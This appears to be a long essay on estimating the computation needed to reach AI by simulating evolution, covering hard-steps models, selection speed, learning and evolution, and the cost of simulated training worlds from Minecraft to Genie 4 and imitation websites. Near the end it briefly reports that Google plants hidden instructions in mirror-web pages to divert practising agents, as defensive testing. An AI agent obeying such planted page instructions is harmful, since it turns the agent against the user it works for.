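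He suggested that our evolution included a few *hard steps*, which are necessary changes that would each take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. If only one is needed, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is twice as likely to succeed. If n are needed one after another, the chance of finishing by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed, the share that finish in the first 80% of the time available is therefore 0.8ⁿ.

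We seem to have arrived about 80% of the way through, with 1.1 billion years left before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

So there probably weren't dozens of hard steps. The model also spaces them evenly on average, with an equal gap between the last step and the end of Earth's habitability. Four steps would divide 5.5 billion years into five gaps of 1.1 billion, which matches the time we have left. When Carter expected Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years, he proposed only one or two steps. He revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

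Hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, so it's unlikely that several came close together. If there were seven hard steps and the last produced humans, the chance that another also occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is less than 1%. Many of the earlier steps may not matter for AI, because an engineer doesn't need to reinvent the cell.

But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson explained why with a puzzle that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years both open after about a quarter of an hour. Similarly, a step in the evolution of the brain could have had odds of one in a hundred or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and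 the fossil record would look the same.

The timing evidence doesn't rule out a very pessimistic view. *Computation complexity of AGI design* suggests that human intelligence combines an "easy" module, which natural selection could improve, with a "hard" one that appeared by sheer luck. Engineers would then have to copy the hard module from the brain, because no practical search could find another. The essay supports this only with a loose analogy to difficult problems in computer science, and its author later called its treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

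### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) use Earth's history to challenge Carter's reasoning. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The average gap between these is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest, which fits the hard-steps model quite well.

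They argue that something that seems to have happened only once wasn't necessarily improbable, because it may have happened several times without leaving traces. Plants and algae got their photosynthetic machinery when an ancestral cell took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a unique event until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have known about them.

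The success of an evolutionary step can also prevent it from happening again. The first organisms to fill a niche may crowd out later ones, and some change the planet so much that they could not evolve again. Early life depended on an atmosphere with almost no oxygen, and photosynthesis then added oxygen to it.

Mills and colleagues also offer a reason for our late arrival that Carter could not think of. Humans and some of their ancestors needed conditions that took billions of years to develop, such as enough oxygen in the air. On this view, evolution moved fairly predictably once the conditions for each step were in place. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

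In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson argues that about three to nine hard steps still explain most of the facts reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if the environment caused part of the delay. The atmospheres of other planets could help show whether there are hard steps. According to Centauri Dreams, if there are none, astronomers should find the full range of atmospheres, from ones like the early Earth's to ones like today's.

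If the environment caused most of the delay in our evolution, for example through a lack of oxygen, the search itself may have been quick, and a simulation wouldn't have to wait for those conditions to change. If luck caused most of the delay, a simulation would need extra runs to get the same luck.

### Pricing the luck

If intelligence evolves on one living planet in N, a straightforward simulation needs about N replays on average. To allow for this, some later authors would multiply the evolution anchor by up to a million, which assumes that intelligence evolves on at least one living planet in a million. The full increase would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP and add about nine years at fivefold annual growth.

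The number six doesn't follow from the selection effect itself. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil points out that we don't know N, which could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe. He agrees that the compute required should probably rise more slowly than N, but if it can rise without limit, the anchor has no upper bound.

Saving progress is one way to slow the rise. Suppose success needs two lucky steps, each with a one in 1,000 chance per run. Starting again after every failure takes about a million runs. Saving the state after the first success takes about 2,000, provided the evaluator can detect that success when it happens. But saving progress doesn't help with a single step whose odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

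Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence moderately supports the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, even without the Self-Indication Assumption. That seems fair for the increase in intelligence from worms to crows. The evidence is much weaker for the origin of neurons and the last step to humans, and a millionfold allowance is a guess about how bad our luck could have been.

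### What trained AI systems add

AI systems trained with gradients are better evidence for the argument from problem difficulty than evolution is. Observers would exist whether or not language models worked, so no selection effect guaranteed that the models would succeed. Unlike evolution, these systems also support the premise that engineers can get some of the abilities that evolution produced by using quite different methods and much less computation.

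Language models hardly bear on the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because they learned largely from human writing. Someone who believes that human intelligence evolved through one wildly improbable step could reply that engineers have only learned from the results of that step and have not repeated it. Evidence against that reply would have to come from a system that developed general abilities without human data, in a world that didn't already contain the answers.

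## How much of evolution's work could a designer skip?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and intelligence is only one way to do that. A designer who selects for intelligence directly could skip much of the testing. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste in natural selection that an engineer could avoid fairly easily.

Much of evolution's selection acted on traits other than intelligence. Immune systems and parasites evolve against each other without making any animal cleverer. Even where intelligence helps, a better brain may need more food or take longer to mature, and those drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. A designer can leave out the parasites and supply a larger brain with more electricity.

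Early death weakens selection for learning, because animals that die young have less time to benefit from what they learn. If nine in ten animals died in floods before their ability to learn made any difference, that ability would matter in only one life in ten. A simulation without floods would therefore need a tenth as many lives.

Evolution also repeats its failures. A mutation that has always been lethal keeps occurring, whereas a program can store the result and reject the next copy without testing it. Evolution does not learn from similarities between mutations either. If 50 similar changes have all done harm, an engineer would probably skip the 51st, but in nature it is still just as likely to occur.

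Populations can get stuck at a local optimum too. A designer might notice this and make the search explore more widely, or set a series of gradually harder tests so that every small gain in ability raises the score. The tests could also be short, since measuring how well an animal solves problems may take far less computation than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves two billion times the computation that trained Grok 4, and cutting it by 10 leaves 20,000 times. Cutting it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, about ten seconds of work for one AI chip, which is hard to believe. A saving that large is more plausible at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, where it would leave slightly less than Grok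 4's total. We can't get a better figure by guessing a factor for each kind of waste and multiplying them, because the kinds overlap.

### How fast can selection improve a genome?

We can also judge evolution's efficiency by how much information a genome can gain in one generation. One common argument puts the limit at a few bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, only two of whom breed. Selection has kept one child in eight, which is 3 bits. If half the children breed, it is 1 bit.

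The physicist David MacKay showed in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* that sex can make improvement much faster than this suggests. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Each generation has twice as many children as parents, and the fitter half of the children survives. Without sex, a child is a copy of one parent with a few bits flipped at random. With sex, the child takes each bit from one of its two parents at random.

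If a genome has 100 million bits and half of them are good, evolution without sex raises fitness by roughly one bit per generation, because selection can only choose between near-copies of whole genomes. Correcting the other 50 million bits then takes about 50 million generations.

With sex, every child is a new mixture, so children differ much more. Their number of good bits typically varies by about √G/2, or 5,000, either side of the average, as the number of heads would in 100 million coin tosses. Keeping the better half raises the average by a large part of that spread, about 0.31 × √G, or 3,100 good bits in one generation, after allowing for the variety that selection removes. The share of good bits at any single position rises only from 50% to 50.003%, but this happens at 100 million positions at once. The whole genome is good after about 25,000 generations, 2,000 times faster than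 without sex.

Sex also lets selection maintain a larger genome despite harmful mutations. If each bit flips with probability m, the largest genome selection can maintain is about 1/m bits without sex and 1/m² with it, according to a reader's summary of MacKay's chapter in the discussion under *Should you expect more speciation after the invention of sex, or less*. With one flip per 100 million bits, those limits are 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ bits. An addendum to Yudkowsky's post reports simulations that also failed to match the one-bit limit and instead followed the 1/m² rule.

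MacKay's model assumes conditions that favor selection. Every bit contributes separately and equally to fitness, the environment never changes, and survival doesn't depend on luck. The population also has to be large enough to keep both versions of each bit until selection eliminates the worse one.

Other ways of measuring the gain give lower limits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) revisits a result Worden first published in 1995, which limits how fast the genetic information expressed in any part of an organism can grow, typically to a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sex. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a general bound on how fast information can accumulate. It also shows that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on each position, which fits MacKay's picture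 of tiny shifts at many positions.

A designer can speed up a search with little extra computation by combining good candidates when the parts of a design contribute separately. When a part is useful only alongside certain others, mixing two designs can separate the parts that made each one work.

### A small genome and a large brain

Evolution had much less to find than the size of the human brain suggests. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the capacity of the genome with the information needed to specify every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking one target out of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about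 600,000 times what the genome can hold (Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude).

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify each one. A human genome has to contain rules for wiring instead. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, though a brain needs more structure than a grid.

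Zador argues that these rules produce much of the behaviour that people credit to learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own species. On this view, most of the data that shape an animal's behaviour come from its ancestors' lives, and its own experience adds a little more. An artificial network that starts from random weights inherits nothing comparable, so its training has to replace evolution as well as learning. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as supervised learning for training on labelled examples.

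Networks need so many examples partly because they start without what evolution put into the genome. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than 10⁷ labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to get through as many. A designer who skips evolution must make up for it with either a good initial structure or more data. The initial structure is small enough to be a reasonable target for a search, though scoring each candidate is slow.

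### How learning turns a peak into a slope

MacKay's model assumes that every good bit helps by itself. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the opposite case, where good bits help only when all of them are present. An organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ settings, about a million, is useful. Nineteen correct connections are worth no more than none, so selection can't favor organisms that are closer to the right setting.

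Each connection has its own gene, with three possible versions, called alleles. A 1 makes the connection, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. The organism gets 1,000 learning trials and sets its switches at random on each one. If it finds the right combination, it stops and keeps those settings. Organisms that succeed sooner have more offspring, but the offspring inherit only the genes, with the question marks still in place.

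An organism with a wrong 1 or 0 among its fixed genes can never succeed. If its fixed genes are all correct, its chance of success depends on how many switches it has left to learn.

| Switches left | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 8 | 256 | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

Every correct gene that replaces a switch now improves the odds of success or shortens the learning, so fitness rises gradually toward what was an isolated peak. If half the genes start as switches and the rest are evenly split between 1 and 0, about one organism in 315 has no wrong gene. Such an organism typically has 13 switches and about an 11% chance of success, which is enough for selection to start acting within a few generations.

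Without learning, evolution never solved the problem in Hinton and Nowlan's simulations. Even an organism born with all 20 correct genes would usually fail to pass on the full combination, because it would mate with an ordinary one. With learning, a child that inherits part of the combination can often find the rest, and correct genes gradually replace the switches. The last few switches tend to remain because learning sets them so quickly that a correct gene gives little advantage. Biologists call this process the *Baldwin effect*, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

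Learning greatly reduced the number of organisms needed, but not necessarily the number of tests. A thousand organisms with 1,000 trials each can use a million trials in one generation, about as many as there are possible settings. Hinton and Nowlan point out that in nature a trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new animal, so it is worth using many trials to reduce the number of animals needed. In a computer, making an organism takes almost no computation, and the trials take up most of it. Random learning may therefore save a simulation very little, even though it helps evolution by letting selection favor partial solutions.

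The effect also depends on the organism recognising the right combination when it finds it, an ability that has to evolve first. Learning adds little where evolution already has a smooth path. Hinton and Nowlan could not say how common such paths are in nature. Evolution's success suggests that they are common, but learning may have helped to create them.

### Gradients and human text

Hinton and Nowlan used random guessing to keep their argument simple, but most real problems allow better learning methods. Gradient training calculates which way to adjust each weight, while selection uses only an overall score. Gradients can replace a great deal of blind testing when the error changes smoothly with the weights, though they would not have helped with the 20 switches, where every wrong setting scores the same.

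Human-made data may let a designer skip even more of this work. A language model can learn from a sentence that thin ice is dangerous, whereas an animal learns this by falling through or inherits its caution from ancestors that avoided the ice. Text also contains arithmetic, scientific methods and long chains of reasoning that people took thousands of years to develop.

The first people to exchange ideas had no existing collection of ideas to learn from. As Byrnes notes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, they had little reason to share ideas before others listened, or to listen before others shared. Programmers can skip that stage because the ideas already exist.

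Language model training runs therefore show how much computation it takes to learn from the products of human evolution and culture. Creating those products may take far more, just as calculus took longer to invent than it takes a student to learn.

The shortcut is least useful for abilities that people can't put into words. Zador quotes Moravec's view that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of mostly unconscious experience, and that abstract thought is a thin and recent addition. Zador concluded in 2019 that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond a mouse's, and recommended aiming for mouse-level intelligence first. Language models learned to write software without first learning to run and climb like a mouse. Human text let their designers start with abstract thought, but it contains much less of the older sensory and motor knowledge.

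### Should evolution design the learner?

Designers could still use evolution for the outer loop and leave the rest to learning. Byrnes argues that people are unlikely to build human-level AI this way if the search has to do most of the design, but he does not object to using search to tune settings in a design people understand. He prefers a comparison in which engineers take evolution's place, the code they write for a learning system corresponds to the genome, and a training run corresponds to an animal's lifetime.

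He thinks automated search is best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, runs in milliseconds but has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. A learning algorithm is less suited to search because it can take weeks to run and depends on a few general principles that people can work out for themselves, such as that things close together in space and time are often related.

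Slow learning limits what a search can discover. If every candidate needs a month to learn from scratch, testing one at a time gives 120 results in ten years. Byrnes expects such a search to gain only dozens of bits, which is enough to adjust a human design but probably not to invent a new kind of learner. Testing candidates in parallel gives more information but takes more computation. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and requires 1,000 full training runs.

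Byrnes also expects an evolved learner to run slowly. If a network needs to store and look up information but its programmers gave it no memory for this, the search might build a memory out of matrix multiplications, which would be much slower than using the memory already on the chip. He thinks the overall slowdown could be several orders of magnitude.

This objection mostly disappears when a language model writes the variants, because they are ordinary programs that can use the chip's memory directly and that people can read. His argument that no automated search had produced a leading learning algorithm has also weakened, because Disco57 has since beaten hand-designed rules on Atari games. But people designed the framework in which Disco57 was found, much as they supplied AdamW to the search that found Lion. His broader prediction that outer loops would refine human designs has therefore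 been fairly accurate.

The best argument for an evolutionary outer loop is that people may not know which built-in assumptions make an animal learn so quickly. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that tuned those assumptions, and he suggests searching over wiring and architecture in artificial networks too. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops this idea by connecting the outer loop to an inner loop of learning through a small artificial genome. The genome can't hold every weight, so the search has to find simple, reusable circuit patterns, which may adapt better when the task changes.

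This approach is promising but not yet proven. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, which also studies how a genome can produce useful circuits, acknowledges that evolving networks has not systematically led to powerful architectures. An outer loop makes the most sense where people can't explain why one design learns better than another, but a short test can show which one does.

### A budget for three searches

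When the candidates are learners, the cost of a search is

total FLOP = candidates × seconds of experience per candidate × FLOP per second of experience

The figures in this table are rounded illustrations, not estimates of what it would take to produce human-level AI.

| Search | Candidates | Seconds of experience each | FLOP per second | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All animals since the first neurons, counted as worms | 10³¹ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁴¹ |
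| One line of mammals over 50 million years | 10¹³ | 10⁸ | 10¹³ | 10³⁴ |
| Variants of a learner that people designed | 10³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The total for the worms matches Cotra's if each worm lives for about 12 days. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, and the number of worms falls within that range. For the mammals, I assume a population of one million and a new generation every five years. Their total leaves out the computation needed to evolve the first mammal. Each designed learner gets about 30 years of experience at one common estimate of the human brain's speed.

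The totals differ mainly because the number of candidates falls by a factor of 10^28 between the worms and the designed learners, while the computation per candidate rises by a factor of only 10^14. The final total is about twice the computation used to train Grok 4.

With only 1,000 candidates, the brain's computing speed becomes a major uncertainty. Published estimates range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would put the total between 10²⁴ and 7 × 10³³ FLOP. A learner that needed one year of experience instead of 30 would reduce the total by a factor of 30.

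The assumption that 1,000 candidates would be enough is even harder to defend. Choosing one of them provides only as much information as answering about ten yes-or-no questions, so people would have to supply nearly all of the design. Engineers and language models can get more from each test by reading the record of what went wrong, which selection on a score alone can't do. But if nobody knows how to design a learner that is already close to good enough, the search will need many more candidates, and each tenfold increase multiplies the total by ten. The totals also leave out the simulation of the world in which the candidates gain their experience, which evolution didn't need.

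## What does it cost to simulate a world to learn in?

The estimates so far count the computation in brains and networks but not in the world around them. Sempere argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that this omission makes Cotra's total for evolution too low. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation of the neurons must also include something for the animal to sense. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs a board as well as a network.

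The objection matters only if simulating the world takes a lot of computation compared with simulating the brains. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the point with Sempere, considered an extra 10% to be within the precision of Cotra's estimate, an extra 100% a concern, a factor of ten a mistake, and a factor of 10¹⁰ "a disaster". Depending on the world simulated, the extra computation could fall anywhere in that range or beyond it.

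| What the computer simulates | FLOP per simulated second | Total over 10¹⁶ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The video game Minecraft, one copy | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Earth's atmosphere, in an older supercomputer model | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Detailed surroundings for each of 10¹⁰ human-sized animals | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| *All animal brains, on Cotra's estimate* | *10²⁵* | *10⁴¹* |
| A weak graphics card for each of 10²¹ worms | 10³² | 10⁴⁸ |
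| Living things and their surroundings, atom by atom | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁶⁰ |

The Minecraft figure is the top speed of the home computer that players were advised to buy. For the atmosphere, Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied a supercomputer's top speed by a billion years and got 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But that machine simulated a day of weather in 25 minutes, and counting only the operations it used lowers the total to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

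The third row is based on how much computation a simulated world could use without changing Cotra's total much. An extra 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per simulated second would add 40%, which is tiny compared with her uncertainty. Dividing it among ten billion human-sized animals would give each one 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough for very detailed graphics. Spreading it over the Earth's surface would give every ten-metre square 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, more than Minecraft needs. An environment for the worms is harder to simulate, because 10²¹ of them would get only 4,000 FLOP/s each.

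The last row comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger Meandering Moose. The blogger argues that neurons have no special place in evolution, because an animal's thinking affects its descendants' DNA only by helping it survive and breed, as its heart and surroundings also do. The blogger therefore estimates the computation needed to simulate every atom, at one operation per atom per second. (The post gives a total of 10⁷⁰, but its own inputs multiply to 10⁶⁰.) One operation per second is far too few, since simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. But the estimate also assumes that a designer must copy everything that mattered in nature, though a much simpler rule might select for the same abilities.

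Cotra expected an AI to use more computation than the simulated world it learns in. Text takes almost no computation to present, and she thought the networks then playing video games used roughly as much computation as the games. A larger network could still learn more from the same game. She was less sure that the AI would use more computation than its world if it had to learn in a rich physical one.

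### How much detail does a learner need?

A detail is worth simulating if it can change what the learner senses or whether its actions work. For example, a robot learning to walk needs realistic friction under its feet but not insects in the grass.

Adding detail to a simulation quickly increases the computation it needs. If a simulation divides space into cells, halving their width requires eight times as many cells. It usually requires twice as many time steps too, because things cross a cell in half the time, so the total computation rises 16-fold. Going from one-metre cells to one-centimetre cells multiplies the computation by 100⁴, or 100 million.

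Ahuja and Schmidt considered leaving out whatever human senses can't detect, but they noted that microorganisms, which are too small to see, may have greatly influenced how intelligence evolved. A program could replace the microbes with a random chance of falling ill, but only if its designers know that illness is the effect that matters. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up after about 15 hours of looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They also noticed that such a world would be a guess about what might be enough, whereas Cotra's estimate was meant to measure what evolution actually used.

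A program can save computation by filling in detail only near the animals. It then has to store what they have already seen, so that a tree that fell yesterday is still on the ground today. Other learners also make a world harder while adding little to the computation needed to simulate it. The rules of Go take almost no computation, but an opponent that keeps improving makes the game harder for years, and the extra computation goes into the networks that play the game rather than into simulating the board.

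The size of the learner matters as much as the detail of the simulated world. Minecraft takes 0.05% as much computation as a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but 50 million times as much as a worm's. Giving each of the 1,000 human-designed learners in the last budget its own copy of Minecraft for 30 years would add only 5 × 10²³ FLOP to the total of 10²⁷. So Sempere's objection is strong against a replay of evolution, in which most of the animals would be tiny, but weak against a search over a few large learners.

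### Thousands of worlds on one chip

Researchers used to run each simulated world on an ordinary processor core and the network on a graphics chip. At every step, the computer copied the state of each world to the chip and the network's actions back, and the chip was idle much of the time.

Newer simulators run both the simulated world and the learner on the graphics chip. The chip can apply one instruction to thousands of numbers at once, so it can advance thousands of copies of a world together. Each copy may run no faster than before, but if 4,096 copies each take 250 steps a second, the learner gets about a million steps of experience a second, and none of that data has to leave the chip.

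Running many copies of a simulation at once works best when every copy needs the same calculations. If one simulated robot falls into a pile of boxes, the program has to calculate dozens of collisions, and the other copies may have to wait. Camera images also slow the simulation, because the chip must draw a picture for each copy at each step.

The prices in this table assume a chip costs $2 an hour and cover only computing. They are rough because a step means something different in each simulator.

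| Simulator | Reported speed | Chips | Cost of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive (2025), road traffic | Over 1 million steps a second | 1 | Under $0.56 |
| Craftax (2024), a simple survival game | A billion steps in under an hour, including learning | 1 | Under $2 |
| Gigaflow (2025), road traffic | 4.4 billion steps an hour, including learning | 8 | $3.60 |
| ManiSkill3 (2025), robot arms with cameras | Up to 30,000 images a second | 1 | $18.50 or more |

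GPUDrive runs a million steps a second, so a billion steps take 1,000 seconds, or 0.28 hours, and cost $0.56 at $2 an hour. Gigaflow, from researchers at Apple, simulates 42 years of driving every hour. The developers chose the tasks and measured the speeds themselves, so a new task with more complicated physics could easily cost ten times as much.

### Years of practice, or hours

A program that learns slowly can still succeed if a simulator gives it enough practice quickly. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played about 45,000 years of the game against itself in ten months. In the same year, Google DeepMind reported that each agent in an early version of AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, had practised for the equivalent of up to 200 years. Human professionals reach a similar level in perhaps a decade, though they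 start out already able to see and use their hands, and with a general idea of what a battle is.

Other researchers have tried to make systems learn more from each step. In 2021, EfficientZero beat the typical score of a human tester on a standard set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play per game. It learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to plan, which takes more computation per step. Atari games are much simpler than Dota 2, so the gap between two hours and 45,000 years doesn't measure how much learning has improved.

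Whether efficient learning saves money depends on how much it costs to simulate each step in the world. In this made-up example, a wasteful learner needs a billion steps, while an efficient one needs only 10 million but uses 200 times as much computation on each step.

| | Wasteful learner | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Cost of learning | $1,000 | $2,000 |
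| Total if a million steps cost $0.001 to simulate | $1,001 | $2,000 |
| Total if a million steps cost $4,200 to simulate | $4.2 million | $44,000 |

The cheap world costs about as much as the fast traffic simulators above, and the expensive one about as much as Genie 4, a world that a neural network generates.

### Worlds that a network has learned

A programmer can write rules for a car or a robot arm, but it's much harder to write them for a busy kitchen. A *world model* is a neural network that learns how a world behaves from recordings of it. Most of the recent ones repeat four steps:

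1. Compress the latest images into a short list of numbers.
2. Combine these numbers with the learner's next action, such as "turn left".
3. Predict the compressed form of the next image.
4. Turn the prediction back into a picture, show it to the learner and use it as part of the input for the next prediction.

Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, learned a model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. An agent then practised only inside this model before being tested in the real game. It had to find a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. No agent had previously found diamonds by learning from recordings alone, and OpenAI's earlier agent used about 100 times as much video.

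The Genie models, also from Google DeepMind, are meant to generate almost any world from a written description. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe a model that generates 24 frames a second and can retain what it showed about a minute earlier. They tested it with SIMA, an agent that plays in three-dimensional worlds. SIMA received a goal and sent its movements to Genie 3, which did not have the goal and predicted what would happen next. The agent could carry out only a limited range of actions, and simulating several independent characters in one world was still a research problem.

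Errors build up because each prediction becomes part of the next input. If the network misplaces a cup by a millimetre in a random direction in every frame, the cup will typically be about 4 centimetres out after a minute, or 1,440 frames. If the errors are all in the same direction, it will be 1.4 metres out. Designers can reduce the drift by adding noise to the recorded images during training, so the network learns to predict well from imperfect ones. They can also keep each practice session short and start it from a real recording.

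Genie 4, which Google announced in October 2026, has better physics and sound but still drifts. According to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026), details and the positions of objects can become inconsistent over long sessions or after complicated edits, and a session lasts about one minute. According to the Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, a scene stays consistent for two minutes. Google still offers Genie 3 for longer sessions, and has extended its limit from 60 seconds to three minutes, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available*.

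Developers have been able to rent Genie 4 since November, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). The price is about $6.05 a minute, according to *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. That is about 10 cents per simulated second, or $3.2 million per simulated year. At this price, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of experience would cost about $140 billion. Even simulating 30 years for each of the 1,000 human-designed learners would cost about $100 billion.

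Speed is a problem too. 凤凰网 reports that the best ordinary account allows ten sessions at once. Each runs in real time, so the account can supply at most ten days of experience a day. A program also can't return to a session after it ends, which makes it hard to save a difficult moment and practise it again.

Google's price probably includes a profit, and it is for a model that can generate almost anything. Dreamer 4's model runs in real time on one chip, so if the chip costs $2 an hour, a simulated second costs about 0.06 cents, roughly 180 times less than with Genie 4. But it simulates only Minecraft, and running the real game costs even less. World models make the most sense for training where people have recordings but no good simulator, or where real-world trials are slow or dangerous.

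A generated world also needs an evaluator. Minecraft records whether the player holds a diamond, but Genie 4 produces only pictures and sound. Mynavi News reports that Google uses a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to judge from the pictures whether each part of a task has succeeded. The second model adds to the cost and is another possible source of error.

### Tasks that evolve with the learner

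A fast simulator is of little use once the learner has mastered everything in it. POET, which evolves obstacle courses and robots together, deals with this by making new courses and discarding those that are too easy or too hard. It then gives priority to the courses least like the ones it already has.

The order of the tasks mattered. When POET's developers trained new robots directly on its hardest courses with the same evolution strategies, the robots failed. They also failed when the developers raised the difficulty steadily from a flat course to the hard one. POET's robots had sometimes succeeded by first learning a skill on a quite different course. One POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or some 61,000 core-hours. At 4 cents per core-hour, that costs about $2,500, which is cheap for a search that generates its own training programme, though the robot and its world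 were both very simple.

POET could only adjust a few numbers that described a course. OMNI-EPIC, which Clune and his colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model write the whole task as a program:

1. The language model looks at tasks from an archive that the agent has already learned or failed, and proposes a new one in words.
2. It writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and the test of success.
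3. It compares the task with similar earlier ones and drops it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning, and the result goes into the archive.

This partly answers Clune's old question of what the fitness function for an environment should be. It uses the language model's estimate of what people find interesting, learned from their writing. The tasks can be far more varied than POET's, but they still have to run in an ordinary physics simulator, and each requires a new training run.

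The learner and the designer can also be the same model. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system for coding and mathematical reasoning, a language model writes small programming puzzles and tries to solve them, while an ordinary computer runs the code to check the answers. The model earns no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is one minus its success rate, so a puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This resembles POET's limits on difficulty, and simulating the world takes almost no compute. But the model had already learned from human text, so its success doesn't show that such a loop could develop these abilities from nothing.

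### Imitation websites

A language model learning to shop or answer email needs software to practise on. On a real website, a mistake could buy something or send a message to a stranger. Companies have therefore built copies of services such as Amazon and Gmail, as TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* describes.

Google's Mirror Dimension is a closed imitation of the web with shops, social networks and bank pages. A person chooses the sort of task an agent should practise, and other agents build the site, according to El Español's *La IA a través del espejo* (2026). A researcher agent works out which features the site needs, a builder writes the code, and a critic inspects the result. These agents can open the site in Chrome, click the buttons and fix what doesn't work. GoogleWatchBlog's *Mirror Web* (2026) explains that building hundreds of interactive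 sites by hand would have taken too much work.

The agent practices in a normal Chrome browser, but Google redirects the browser's traffic to a local server. Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026) gives the example of a task in which the agent has to find a product and apply a discount code. Google can also hide instructions in a page to divert the agent from its task, and it runs more than 1,000 of these attacks a day.

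Running such a site takes very little computation. If a task keeps two processor cores busy for ten minutes at 4 cents per core-hour, running the site costs 1.3 cents. If the agent reads and writes 500,000 tokens at $2 per million, running the agent costs $1. Most of the computation goes into the agent, as Cotra expected.

If engineers spend $20,000 building one of these sites and agents practise on it 10,000 times, construction adds $2 to each attempt, twice the cost of running the agent. Using the site more often would lower that figure, but an agent that practises too long on one shop may learn that shop's layout instead of general shopping skills. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

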